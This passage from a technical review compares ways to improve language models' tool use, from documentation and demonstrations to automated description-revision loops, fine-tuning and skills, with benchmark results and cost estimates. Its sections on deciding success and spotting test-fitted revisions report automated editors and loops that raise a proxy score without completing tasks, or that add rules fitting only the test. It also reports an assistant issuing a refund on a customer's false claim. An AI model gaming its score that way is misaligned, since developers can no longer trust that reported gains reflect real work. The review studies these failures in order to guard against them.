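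With a closed model, a developer can replace general advice with a condition the model can check, such as "If the user gives a budget, call `set_max_price`." Neither study tested this kind of wording, so it needs its own test, including on requests where the model shouldn't call any tool.

If a step must always happen, the program should enforce it. Paipuru recommends `tool_choice`, a setting in vendors' interfaces that can force the model to call a particular tool. The program can also make the call itself before the model starts. For the home search, the program could reject `search` calls until `set_location` and `set_buy_or_rent` have run, and return an error that names the missing call.

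## How much human work is needed, and what the model can do instead

All the fixes so far need someone to produce documentation, demonstrations, and test requests that show whether a change has helped. Xu and colleagues reported in 2023 that producing their material took one developer about a day per tool. They didn't publish a record of the hours, and one passage counts only the fine-tuning data in that day, while another also counts the demonstrations.

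### What the developer day paid for

The fine-tuning data came from templates. A template pairs a request that has gaps in it, such as a search for homes "in {location} with {num_beds} bedrooms", with calls that have the same gaps. For the home search, the researchers expanded their demonstrations into 100 templates. A program filled in each template 18 times from lists of cities, prices and other values to make 1,800 training examples.

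| Tool | Demonstrations | Templates | Test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | 18 | 90 | 100 |
| Cat pictures | 12 | 40 | 100 |
| Home search | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Trip booking | 11 | 30 | 120 |
| Google Sheets | 10 | 1 | 70 |
| Simulated household chores | 83 | 1 | 100 |
| Simulated robot arm | 74 | 1 | 105 |
| Simulated online shop | 1,533, or 200 short ones | 2 | 100 |

A single template in the table means an empty form that held a whole demonstration, so the demonstrations doubled as training data.

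Only the demonstrations went into the prompt. The templates and lists of values were for fine-tuning, so a developer who changes only the prompt can skip them.

The figure of one day leaves out the test requests, the program that runs and checks the calls, and upkeep when a tool changes. The last three tools in the table also built on other people's work, such as the recorded shopping sessions.

### A budget for the home search

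The times below are rough estimates, chosen so that the items in the 2023 figure add up to eight hours.

| Work | Amount | Hours | In the 2023 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 15 functions, 10 minutes each | 2.5 | No |
| Demonstrations | 10, at 6 minutes each | 1 | Yes |
| Test requests with correct calls | 100, at 6 minutes each | 10 | No |
| Program to run and check the calls | | 3 | No |
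| Reading failures and revising | Two rounds | 2 | No |
| **Total for prompt-level fixes** | | **18.5** | |
| Templates | 100, at 3 minutes each | 5 | Yes |
| Lists of values, generating the data | | 2 | Yes |
| **Total with fine-tuning** | | **25.5** | |

By these estimates, a developer who changes only the prompt needs one hour of the work counted in the well-known one-day figure, plus 17.5 hours that the figure leaves out. Writing test requests takes more than half of the total time. Starting with 30 requests would save seven hours, but the margin of error on an 80% success rate would grow from 8 to 14 percentage points.

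The work of upkeep depends on what changes. If the service renames `set_location`, every demonstration, template and test request needs the new name, but a script can replace it in minutes. A change of meaning takes longer to handle. If `set_max_price` starts to include service charges, for example, the name and schema stay the same, but a person has to find every example whose correct answer has changed. A fine-tuned model may also need retraining.

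### Letting a model revise the documentation

Much of this work is repetitive, and a language model can do the most repetitive part, which is reading failures and rewording the documentation. The usual loop goes like this:

1. Divide the test requests into a learning set, a checking set and a final set.
2. Run the model on the learning set and collect the failures, along with the correct calls.
3. Give the failures and the current documentation to an editor, which is a language model with instructions to revise the text.
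4. Run the revised documentation on the checking set. Keep it if more requests succeed, and otherwise return to the previous version.
5. Repeat until the score stops rising, then run the final set once.

Suppose the home search counts a studio flat as having zero bedrooms, but the model writes `set_num_beds(1)` whenever somebody asks for a studio. After reading two such failures, the editor might add "For a studio, use 0", which would also fix the studio requests in the checking set. If it instead added "People moving to Oakland want three bedrooms", that could fix a failure in the learning set but would fix nothing in the checking set, so the program would discard it.

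#### One rewrite or many

Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft timed a specialist tuning the description of one skill by hand. This took 120 minutes, while their automated loop took 3.8 minutes. Across all nine skills of a workplace assistant, the hand-tuned descriptions gave an average F1 of 79.4%, and replacing one at a time with an automatic version gave 79.2%.

A single rewrite scored 79.2%, the same as the full loop. On a public collection of about 16,000 tools, one rewrite raised F1 by 4.5 points, ten rounds by 4.7 and thirty by 5.1. Giving the editor five requests that belonged to a tool and five that didn't worked about as well as giving it twenty of each.

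The 3.8 minutes, like the developer day, leave out earlier human work, because product experts and engineers had already written the 372 test cases. Microsoft's assistant also had little room for improvement. Descriptions that a model wrote from the skills' names alone, without reading any failures, scored 78.4%. The test measured only whether the assistant picked the right skill, so it doesn't show whether one rewrite is enough to fix wrong arguments.

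#### Revising the system prompt as well

*JTPRO*, a method from Oracle, revises the tool descriptions and the system prompt together. Its editor moves conventions that many tools share, such as date formats, into the system prompt and leaves rules for a single tool in that tool's description. In one case, it distinguished two nearly identical tools, `get_all_countries` and `get_countries_list`, by adding a rule to use the second for requests about investing and the first for everything else.

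The table gives the percentage of requests on which the model chose the right tool and filled in every argument correctly.

| Model | 500 tools, before | 500 tools, after | 1,000 tools, before | 1,000 tools, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.0 | 69.4 | 58.2 | 63.6 |
| o3-mini | 59.5 | 65.3 | 51.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 | 62.7 | 74.4 | 62.4 | 73.6 |

The test had 121 requests, so the smallest gains amount to about seven requests and could each be due to chance. All six results improved, though, which is less likely to be chance. Revising only the system prompt, using an earlier method called GEPA, raised GPT-5 to just 66.1% with 500 tools and 67.8% with 1,000.

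The method needs a small number of labelled requests, meaning requests paired with the correct calls. On a set of 124 business tools, Oracle's researchers gave it one request per tool to learn from and one to check against, or 248 in all. GPT-5's success rate rose from 68.8% to 84.7%, and to 85.2% with four times as many labelled requests. The extra labels helped GPT-4o mini more, raising its success rate from 60.2% to 66.8%. Oracle built this test itself and hasn't released it.

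#### Learning an undocumented tool by trying it

Sometimes there is no useful documentation to revise. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) took functions from the Berkeley leaderboard, replaced their names with meaningless ones and removed some or all of their documentation. A model attempted each request, and an editor read the record and wrote down what it could infer about the functions. The model then tried again with the new documentation. The editor never saw the correct answer, and it usually stopped making changes after two or three rounds.

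When the documentation described the functions but not their parameters, GPT-5 failed every request because it kept calling the functions without arguments. The loop raised its success rate to 86%, compared with 95% for the complete documentation. With no descriptions or parameter names, the loop reached 80%. Play2Prompt, an older method that tests each tool separately, reached 44%. These scores include some benefit from practice, because the model learned the functions on the same request it then had to answer.

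The loop did much worse when a tool's behaviour was hard to see in its results. In one test, the model had to choose among chess programs of different strengths that looked identical from outside. With documentation that gave their strengths, GPT-5 picked the best one every time. After the loop had run on practice games, GPT-5 picked it 29% of the time, barely up from 25% with no documentation. Anyone who knew the programs could have described their strengths in one sentence.

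The choice of editor matters too. GPT-5 mini succeeded on 62% of one group of requests when GPT-5 had edited the functions' documentation, and on 54% when it had edited the documentation itself. A stronger editor adds little to the running cost because it runs only when the documentation needs work.

#### Changing the tool itself

Rewording a tool's description can't supply information that the tool doesn't return, so *AT-AT*, which Netflix researchers published in October 2026, can edit the tools' code as well as their descriptions. The researchers tested it on simulated customer service, with GPT-4.1 as the assistant and Claude Opus 4.7 as the editor, and ran every test task 30 times.

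| Subject | Original tools | Descriptions and code edited | Only descriptions edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 59.2% | 51.3% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Telecom | 29.5% | 36.8% | 31.2% |

Only the telecom gain from editing both was clearly larger than chance. In a typical telecom failure, the customer had three phone lines and the assistant checked the wrong one. The editor added a function that finds a line from its phone number. Without this function, the assistant stopped at the wrong line in 7 of 30 runs of one task.

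The editing itself cost between $2 and $11 per subject. But the gains may not carry over to other assistants. When the researchers repeated the test with five different models and averaged the results, no subject improved significantly and telecom got slightly worse.

The weak results for description edits don't necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues, because the two tests involved different failures. Microsoft's assistant had to choose between similar skills, which depends on wording, while Netflix's had to work out facts from tool results.

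### Instructions written by people and by models

Coding agents and similar programs can also load skills, which are folders of instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts and templates. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared skills written by people with skills that agents wrote for themselves, using 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and office work. To avoid giving away the answers, the researchers rejected any skill that contained task-specific file names, values or commands.

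The human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent program, and every combination improved. For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before it attempted the task.

| Agent and model | No skills | Change with human-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
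| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The logs suggested three reasons for the losses. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent effort writing skills when they needed it for the task, and some followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently. *FinSkillBench* (2026) suggests that getting agents to open the files isn't enough. In its finance tasks, agents loaded their own skills in nearly 98% of runs, excluding one model, but the skills rarely made the answers more accurate.

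Models do better when they write the instructions after trying the tasks. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models attempt practice tasks, then asked a model to turn the logs of both successes and failures into written instructions, called a skill. They tested the skill on new tasks of the same kind. Across 150 combinations of the model that wrote the skill, the model that used it and the subject, about three quarters of the skills improved performance and a quarter worsened it. On multi-step tool calling, 25 of 30 helped, with average gains of 1 to 5 points depending on the model that used them.

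This is probably because a model that hasn't tried a task can only write down what it already knows, while a log can contain facts that are new to it, such as an error message about a missing "#". The model that performed best also didn't always write the best skills. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 scored highest without a skill but wrote the least helpful skills of the five writers, while the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the most helpful ones.

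*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), unlike Huang and colleagues, included human-written skills. In a test built around tasks that depend on skills, it found that agents' own skills were better than none but worse than those written by people.

Instructions written by people don't always help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested developers' general guidance for coding agents, such as style rules and notes on architecture, in three Python projects. It found no improvement in the correctness of the code, although the test was too small to rule out a gain of up to 10 or 15 points. In *SkillsBench*, human-written skills helped most in natural science (29 points) and much less in software engineering (12 points), which models know well from training. For the home search, a person's time is therefore better spent on facts such as the rule about studios than on general advice about calling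 functions.

### What still needs a person

A model can draft most of the material in the home-search budget. If a person checks the documentation and demonstrations instead of writing them, spends two minutes on each test request and reads the proposed revisions, the work might fall from 18.5 hours to about six. More than half of that time would still go to the test requests. Anthropic reports that its coding agent can produce dozens of them, with answers, after exploring a set of tools. A person needs to check them because a model may misread a tool the same way when it writes the answer and when it takes the test, and the loop would then reward the mistake.

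#### Deciding what counts as success

A loop improves whatever its score measures, which may not be what users want. Netflix also tried *AT-AT* on three of its own MCP servers, editing only the descriptions. The loop's score gave a failed task up to half a point, depending on how many of the task's calls ran without an error. On one server, errors fell from 73 to 37 and the average score rose from 22% to 35%, but the assistant completed none of the five test tasks before or after the edits. On another, the assistant passed 80% of tasks both before and after, while a separate score for the quality of its answers fell from 88% to 80%.

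Some of these decisions require knowledge of the business. If somebody asks for "about $4,000 a month", the correct tool call might set the limit at 4,000 or somewhat higher. A model can't learn from the tool which the company prefers, so someone has to choose before the test can mark either call as wrong.

#### Spotting revisions that fit only the test

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the loop raised one skill's score on its training requests from 67% to 95%. On the separate test, the whole assistant scored 79.7% with the loop's description and 79.4% with the hand-written one. A checking set catches many revisions like this one, but not all. Small differences can also be noise. In Netflix's retail test, one rival method returned the tools unchanged, and they scored 0.9 points lower when the researchers ran them again.

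A person can also check the edits by reading them. *JTPRO* changed 55 of 500 descriptions in one test, few enough to read in an hour or two. Suspicious edits include names and numbers copied from test requests, and rules that someone who knows the tool would not recognize.

#### Protecting actions that can't be undone

A loop that learns by trying calls will make some wrong ones, which are harmless with chess programs but could send real payments with a payment tool. To avoid this, the developer can give the loop a test copy of the tool, have it learn from existing logs as *AT-AT* does, or compare the text of its calls with the correct ones without running them, as *JTPRO* does.

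The finished tools need safeguards too. In one of Netflix's simulated airline tasks, a customer demanded a full refund, claiming to have booked ten hours earlier, but the booking was about 13 days old. When the editor could change only the descriptions, the assistant saw the booking date but still accepted the claim and issued the refund. When the editor could change the code, it made the tool return the hours since booking and whether the 24-hour limit had passed, and the assistant refused the refund.

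The clearer output helped, but the model still made the final decision. A safer tool would check the date itself and reject the refund. For actions without such a simple rule, MCP lets a server label a tool as destructive, and the application can ask a person to approve each call. Edits to a tool's code need the same caution. In the retail test, the editor rewrote how a tool applies a replacement item's price to a customer's order. A mistake there would charge people the wrong amount, so a developer should review and test the edit like any other change to payment software.

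## How far prompt-level fixes close the gap with stronger models and with training

If a model still fails after a developer has improved its documentation, demonstrations and system prompt, the developer can fine-tune it or switch to a stronger model. Both cost money, and how much they improve results depends on how well the weaker model already performs with the improved prompt.

A fair comparison has to give the stronger model the better prompt as well. A small model with good demonstrations may outperform a large one that has none. But a developer who switched to the large model would keep the demonstrations, and the large model would probably improve too.

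### The 2023 results for all eight tools

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with three open models, first with documentation only and then with three retrieved demonstrations added. The last set-up combined the demonstrations with the system prompt and, for the open models, fine-tuning.

The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on a mix of 9,704 examples for all eight tools, most of them generated from templates. Each training text began with documentation, followed by several requests with their correct calls, and the model learned to predict every set of calls. This worked better than learning to predict only the last set, especially when the prompt at test time contained demonstrations.

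Each table cell gives the results with documentation only, then with demonstrations, then with everything. The robot arm has no separate documentation, so it has no first figure.

| Task | GPT-4 | StarCoder | LLaMA 30B | CodeGen 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | 81.3 → 93 → 99 | 32 → 91 → 99 | 39 → 78 → 100 | 7 → 63.7 → 97.7 |
| Cat pictures | 97.4 → 96 → 98 | 71 → 84 → 97 | 49 → 84 → 94 | 78 → 72 → 99 |
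| Home search | 76.6 → 97 → 98 | 7 → 82 → 83 | 0 → 66 → 87 | 0 → 52 → 82 |
| Trip booking | 91.5 → 96.7 → 99.2 | 13.3 → 51.7 → 80.8 | 0 → 45 → 85.8 | 0 → 28.3 → 77.5 |
| Google Sheets | 5.7 → 62.9 → 68.6 | 5.9 → 48 → 21.2 | 0 → 37.1 → 2.9 | 1.4 → 31.5 → 19.8 |
| Robot arm | 81 → 83.8 | 21.9 → 13.9 | 34.3 → 7.5 | 15.2 → 16.2 |
| Household chores | 8 → 23.5 → 21.7 | 3.7 → 19.4 → 18.4 | 0.3 → 21.7 → 24.3 | 1 → 15.7 → 17.2 |
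| Online shop | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0 → 30.6 → 0 | 0 → 6.6 → 3.5 |

The first six rows show success rates in per cent. The chores row shows how much of the model's list of actions matches a reference solution in the same order. The shop row shows a reward out of 100, obtained with the shortened demonstrations.

The study's best-known result is that its techniques raised open models' success rates by up to 90 percentage points. The largest gain was CodeGen's on the weather service, from 7% to 97.7%. Demonstrations alone raised CodeGen's success rate to 63.7%, so the full gain depends on fine-tuning as well as on the prompt.

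### The gap between StarCoder and GPT-4

With only demonstrations in the prompt, StarCoder did best of the three open models on most tasks. The table shows how many points it scored below GPT-4 with the same prompt.

| Task | Documentation only | With demonstrations | With everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | 49.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Cat pictures | 26.4 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Home search | 69.6 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
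| Trip booking | 78.2 | 45.0 | 18.4 |
| Google Sheets | −0.2 | 14.9 | 47.4 |
| Robot arm | | 59.1 | 69.9 |

On the home search task, demonstrations cut the gap from 69.6 points to 15, and adding both the system prompt and fine-tuning left it at 15.

Trip booking is a harder task of the same kind. It has 20 functions, and the program must call different ones depending on whether the user wants tickets, a hotel or both. Three demonstrations can't show many of those cases, and with them StarCoder was still 45 points behind. With all the techniques combined, the gap fell to 18.4 points. Most of that gain probably came from fine-tuning, because the training data contained 1,800 trip-booking examples.

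On Google Sheets, StarCoder and GPT-4 both failed on about 94% of requests when given only documentation, so there was no gap between them. Demonstrations helped both models but helped GPT-4 more, which opened a gap of 14.9 points. When all the techniques were combined, StarCoder's success rate fell from 48% to 21.2%, while GPT-4's rose slightly.

Fine-tuning probably caused that fall. CodeGen's results separate the techniques' effects more clearly. It got 31.5% of the Google Sheets requests right with demonstrations, and 16.4% with demonstrations and fine-tuning but no system prompt. LLaMA got 37.1% with demonstrations alone and 4.3% after fine-tuning alone.

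Only 118 of the 9,704 training examples, about 1%, were for Google Sheets. By Xu and colleagues' complexity score, they were also further from the test requests than the ten demonstrations were (12.1 against 8.4). The models may therefore have learned patterns from the other tools that did not suit Google Sheets. The robot arm had only 74 training examples, and LLaMA and StarCoder also got worse on it.

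### "Competitive in four of eight tasks"

Xu and colleagues report that their techniques made open models competitive with GPT-4 in four of the eight tasks: the weather service, the cat pictures, the household chores and the online shop. Those techniques include fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show the effect of prompts alone.

Every model scored 94% or above on the weather and cat tasks. But each request there needs only one call, and the training data covered all nine weather functions and all six cat functions, so the models had little to work out beyond the arguments.

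On the other two tasks, every model did badly. The chores were scored by how closely a plan matched the reference solution, and LLaMA did best with 24.3 out of 100, while GPT-4 scored 21.7. There are many sensible ways to read a book or make coffee, so a plan can score low and still be useful, but such low scores are weak evidence that two models are equally good. In the online shop, GPT-4 scored zero and the best open model scored 3.5.

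GPT-4's score of zero is also hard to take as a measure of its ability, because LLaMA 65B, a larger version of the same open model, scored 41.2 with the shortened demonstrations. Xu and colleagues don't explain the zero, which may have come from the form of GPT-4's answers.

With prompt changes alone, the open model StarCoder came close to GPT-4 on one task with a meaningful score, the weather service. The comparison favours StarCoder more when it has demonstrations and GPT-4 has only documentation. StarCoder then scored higher on the weather service (91% to 81.3%) and Google Sheets (48% to 5.7%). It also led by five points on the home search, though that could be due to chance, and it still lost heavily on trip booking.

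#### The same demonstrations in 27 models

The benefit of demonstrations depended heavily on the model. Xu and colleagues gave the same three-demonstration set-up to 27 models, and success rates on the home search task ranged from 0% to 97%. Within the LLaMA family, the 13B model succeeded on 45% of cases, the 30B model on 66% and the 65B model on 84%.

Training on code partly compensated for smaller size. StarCoder has about a quarter as many weights as LLaMA 65B but did nearly as well on the home search. Fine-tuning to follow general instructions didn't help. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 13B trained this way, got 44% right, about the same as LLaMA 13B.

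### How much fine-tuning contributed

To find out which technique mattered most, Xu and colleagues added each one separately to the documentation-only set-up, then removed each one separately from the full set. They counted the tasks that improved or got worse.

| Change | LLaMA | StarCoder | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the system prompt | 4 better | 4 better | 4 better |
| Add demonstrations | 8 better | 8 better | 8 better |
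| Add fine-tuning | 7 better | 7 better | 7 better |
| Remove the system prompt | none worse | 2 worse | 3 worse |
| Remove demonstrations | 3 worse | 4 worse | 5 worse |
| Remove fine-tuning | 5 worse | 5 worse | 7 worse |

They conclude that fine-tuning helped most, mainly because removing it hurt the most tasks. The counts are a rough guide at best, because a gain of one point counts the same as a gain of 80, and tasks that improve when a technique is removed aren't counted. CodeGen's count for demonstrations also looks one too high, since its result on the cat pictures fell from 78% to 72% when demonstrations were added.

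The detailed results for LLaMA give a better idea of what each technique could do alone.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Fine-tuning only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Cat pictures | 84 | 94 | 94 |
| Home search | 66 | 85 | 87 |
| Trip booking | 45 | 87.5 | 85.8 |
| Google Sheets | 37.1 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Household chores | 21.7 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
| Online shop | 30.6 | 20.8 | 0 |

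The researchers' conclusion holds for LLaMA on the first four tasks, where fine-tuning alone did about as well as everything together, and clearly better than demonstrations on three. It doesn't hold for StarCoder on the home search, where demonstrations had already brought the model to 82% and everything else added one point.

Demonstrations and fine-tuning teach the model the same facts, such as which function sets the rent limit and which call comes last, so whichever a developer applies first will seem to produce most of the improvement. Since demonstrations are cheaper, it is more useful to measure how much fine-tuning adds to them. On the home search, adding fine-tuning and the system prompt to demonstrations gained 1 point for StarCoder, 21 for LLaMA and 30 for CodeGen, which had scored lowest with demonstrations alone.

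Techniques can also interfere with one another. In the online shop, LLaMA scored 30.6 with demonstrations and 20.8 with fine-tuning, but zero with all the techniques combined. CodeGen scored 17.5 with demonstrations and fine-tuning, and adding the system prompt cut this to 3.5. Developers who combine fixes should test the combination, even if each fix helped on its own.

### What training adds to recent models

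Other 2023 projects relied more heavily on fine-tuning. Gorilla trained a LLaMA model to write API calls and included retrieved documentation in some training prompts so that the model could adapt when the documentation changed. ToolLLM trained LLaMA on ChatGPT-written requests and solutions for more than 16,000 web APIs. Today's models are already trained to use tools, so further fine-tuning has to teach them something about particular tools or a particular kind of work.

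#### More tools, with and without training

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeART*, tested this on questions about series of numbers, such as stock prices and temperature records. They gave Qwen3 8B up to 21 tools for tasks such as computing statistics, finding anomalies and making forecasts. They also trained a version of it on about 75,000 examples of tool use that GPT-4o wrote. The table gives accuracy in per cent on TimeMQA, one of their two tests.

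| Tools offered | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.5 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 42.1 | 53.7 |
| 15 | 39.8 | 55.2 |
| 21 | 40.3 | 57.1 |

Extra tools made the untrained model slightly worse and the trained model much better. The untrained model's score fell by only three points, and not steadily, so its decline is weaker evidence than the trained model's rise. Having some tools did help the untrained model, which scored about 35% with none, but it couldn't make use of more than a few.

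The training had four stages. The model first learned to predict what each tool would return, including tools that were wrong for the question. It then learned to imitate GPT-4o's choices. Next it wrote explanations of why GPT-4o's choice was better than the alternatives, and finally it trained on those explanations. Wu and colleagues credit the first stage with teaching the model the limits of each tool.

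The study also compared the trained model with alternatives that need fewer resources, all using the same 21 tools. The figures for MTBench, its other test, are averages over twelve sets of questions.

| Arrangement | TimeMQA | MTBench |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule that picks a tool by type of question | 38.7 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3 8B with examples in the prompt | 41.2 | 51.6 |
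| Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model, with examples | 46.8 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 57.1 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with examples | not given | 60.1 |

Examples in the prompt helped a lot on MTBench and hardly at all on TimeMQA. Switching to the newer small model, still with examples, achieved about a third of training's gain on TimeMQA and almost half on MTBench. On MTBench, the trained 8B model matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger model given only examples.

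Two people then examined the tool calls in 200 answers. The trained model chose a suitable tool in 84.7% of calls, compared with 62.3% for the untrained model with examples. It set the arguments correctly in 79.2% (against 54.8%) and used the result correctly in 82.5% (against 58.1%).

The experiment doesn't show that a model needs training to cope with 21 tools, because the researchers didn't try a retriever, shorter descriptions or a clearer rule for choosing between tools, any of which might have helped. They expect the advantage of training to shrink as new models come out. They also note that adding a tool requires repeating the first training stage.

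#### Reinforcement learning for large sets of tools

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct tool calls, which is useful for long tasks with many acceptable solutions.

Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, used it at Microsoft to train Qwen3 4B on 304 tasks involving 28 MCP servers. GPT-5 wrote scoring criteria for each task, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights scored the attempts. The main measure was how fully the model met the requirements of 104 new tasks, scored from 0 to 10.

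| Model and arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, loading one server's tools at a time | 2.73 |
| Qwen3 4B, loading individual tools as needed | 2.36 |
| The same, with calls written as a Python program | 2.94 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 4.15 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, all tools loaded | 4.38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, loading individual tools as needed | 3.62 |

The trained 4B model came close to Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion weights and is roughly 250 times as large. However, at 4.15 out of 10, most of a typical task is still unfinished. One passage of the paper gives the best score as 3.91, which conflicts with the 4.15 in the results table, and explains that the researchers had not yet combined task-specific criteria with Python programs.

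Loading individual tools on demand lowered both models' scores before training, but after training it was part of the best arrangement for the small model. As with the time-series tools, the model learned through training to use an arrangement it had handled badly before. Having the model write its calls as a program helped by about half a point without training, but reinforcement learning added twice as much.

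#### When fine-tuning adds little

Fine-tuning did much less in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, where simply renaming tools beat it on several measures. When they doubled the training data to about 5,000 examples, accuracy on RoTBench, a test with different tools from those in the training data, fell from 61.0% to 59.1%. That is a difference of only two requests out of 105, but it shows no gain from the extra data.

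The training data probably explain the difference from Wu and colleagues' result. They trained on the same 21 tools the model would use, with about 15 times as many examples. RoTBench tested whether training on one set of tools would help with another, and the model got three more requests right after training. Xu and colleagues' models likewise improved on the tools with 1,800 varied examples and got worse on Google Sheets, which had 118.

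Renaming and fine-tuning can also work better together than separately. On one part of MetaTool, Llama 3.1 8B got 77.6% right with fine-tuning alone, 75.9% with renaming alone and 80.8% with both. On RoTBench, however, renaming alone gave the best result.

### A weaker model with good instructions against a stronger one without

Recent tests of skills, the folders of instructions that coding agents can load, provide the clearest modern comparisons between small and large models.

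*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 19 combinations of model and agent program on about 1,000 tasks. The researchers work at Tessl, which runs a registry of skills. A language model wrote the tasks and scoring criteria from about 500 published skills, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the results out of 100. Half the score was for completing the task and half for following the skill's instructions.

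Li and colleagues scored the *SkillsBench* tasks with pass-or-fail checks that don't depend on a language model's judgement. The table compares pairs of models from both studies. The *SkillsBench* figures all come from one agent program, OpenHands.

| Stronger model, weaker model | Stronger without skills | Weaker with skills | Gap, neither has skills | Gap, both have skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
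| *Tessl tasks (score)* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 | 76.6 | 84.1 | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano | 74.2 | 81.9 | 11.2 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash Lite | 70.4 | 71.4 | 12.1 | 17.1 |
| *SkillsBench (% passed)* | | | | |
| GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 | 51.5 | 58.4 | 18.8 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.5 | 41.4 | 21.6 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash Lite | 33.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 32.7 |

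On the Tessl tasks, the small models with skills beat the large ones without them in all three pairs. The scoring accounts for part of this result, because half of the score is for following conventions that a model without the skill has no access to. For example, one skill requires the new `hf` command for the Hugging Face model library instead of the older `huggingface-cli`, and a model that used the old command would lose points under several criteria.

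Task-completion scores are less affected by this. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93.0 with skills at $0.11 per task, and Opus 4.8 scored 93.3 without them at $2.66. On these tasks, the small model with good instructions did about as well as the large model without them, for about a twenty-fourth of the price.

The gap between Opus and Haiku also shrank when both had skills, partly because Opus already completed nearly all the tasks and could gain only four points. On the harder *SkillsBench* tasks, some gaps grew. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained four points from the skills, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 19.

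GLM 5.1, an open model, is the best example of a narrowing gap. It gained 25.7 points from skills, the most of any model, and passed more tasks with them than GPT-5.5 did without them. Li and colleagues also report that MiniMax M2.7 with skills beat GLM 5.1 without them, but the difference was 2.2 points on 87 tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

In an earlier version of *SkillsBench*, as reported in *SoK* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 27.7% of tasks with skills, while Claude Opus 4.5 passed 22.0% without them. Skills lowered the score on 16 of the 84 tasks in that version, and the largest drop was on tasks where the model already did well without them.

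Prompt-level fixes don't reliably help weak models more than strong ones. Tool search raised Opus 4's accuracy more than Opus 4.5's, but the smallest models in *SkillsBench* were among those that gained least from skills. Their failures often came after they had opened the skill, so finding the instructions was rarely the main problem.

#### Short instructions for small models

A small model may need a different version of the same instructions. In *SkillsBench*, compact skills raised the pass rate by 19.0 points, standard-length ones by 21.5, and the most exhaustive ones by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained less (10.1 points) than tasks with two or three (19.0). These comparisons involve different tasks, so length may not fully explain the differences.

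*Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) varied the amount of detail in the instructions for the same simulated household tasks. Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion weights did best with concise instructions, and the version with 27 billion did best with detailed ones. Qwen3 4B is the same size as the smallest of these Gemma models but did best with a moderate amount of detail, so a developer can't choose the length from model size alone. Giving a small model a prompt tuned for a large one may make the small model look worse than it is.

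The program a model runs in also affects the comparison. In *SkillsBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 with skills passed 61.2% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored eight points lower outside Google's own program. These differences are nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1, and changing the program costs less than training a model.

#### Matching on one step and not the next

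A weaker model can catch up with a stronger one at choosing tools and still fail at using them. With new tool names, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right combination of tools for 88.3% of MetaTool's multi-tool requests, compared with 85.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the original names. On RoTBench, Llama chose the right tool for 68.6% of requests and Sonnet for 83.3%.

The gap in identifying parameters was much wider. Llama identified the right parameters for 18.1% of RoTBench requests, and Sonnet for 67.6%. The renaming had hardly changed Llama's figure. A developer who tested only tool choice might therefore replace Sonnet with Llama and find that most calls failed.

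### Choosing between a better prompt, training and another model

Running the test requests once with a stronger model and the same prompt is a cheap way to locate the problem. If the stronger model also fails, the prompt probably lacks something. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 scored 5.7% on Google Sheets, and demonstrations and a system prompt raised its score to 68.6%. If the stronger model succeeds, the prompt contains enough information for a capable model, and the weaker model needs that information in an easier form or needs to be trained or replaced.

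The choice between fine-tuning a small model and using a larger one depends heavily on the number of tasks. On the Tessl tasks, moving from GPT-5.4 nano to GPT-5.4, both with skills, raised the score from 81.9 to 88.2 and the cost per task from $0.08 to $1.10. In the home-search budget, preparing training data took about seven hours, or $700 at $100 an hour. That would cover the larger model's extra cost on about 690 tasks, which is more than three months of use at 50 tasks a week, with no model to train, host or retrain when the tools change. At 5,000 tasks a day, a fine-tuned small model would save enough to cover the data preparation within hours, if fine-tuning did close the gap.

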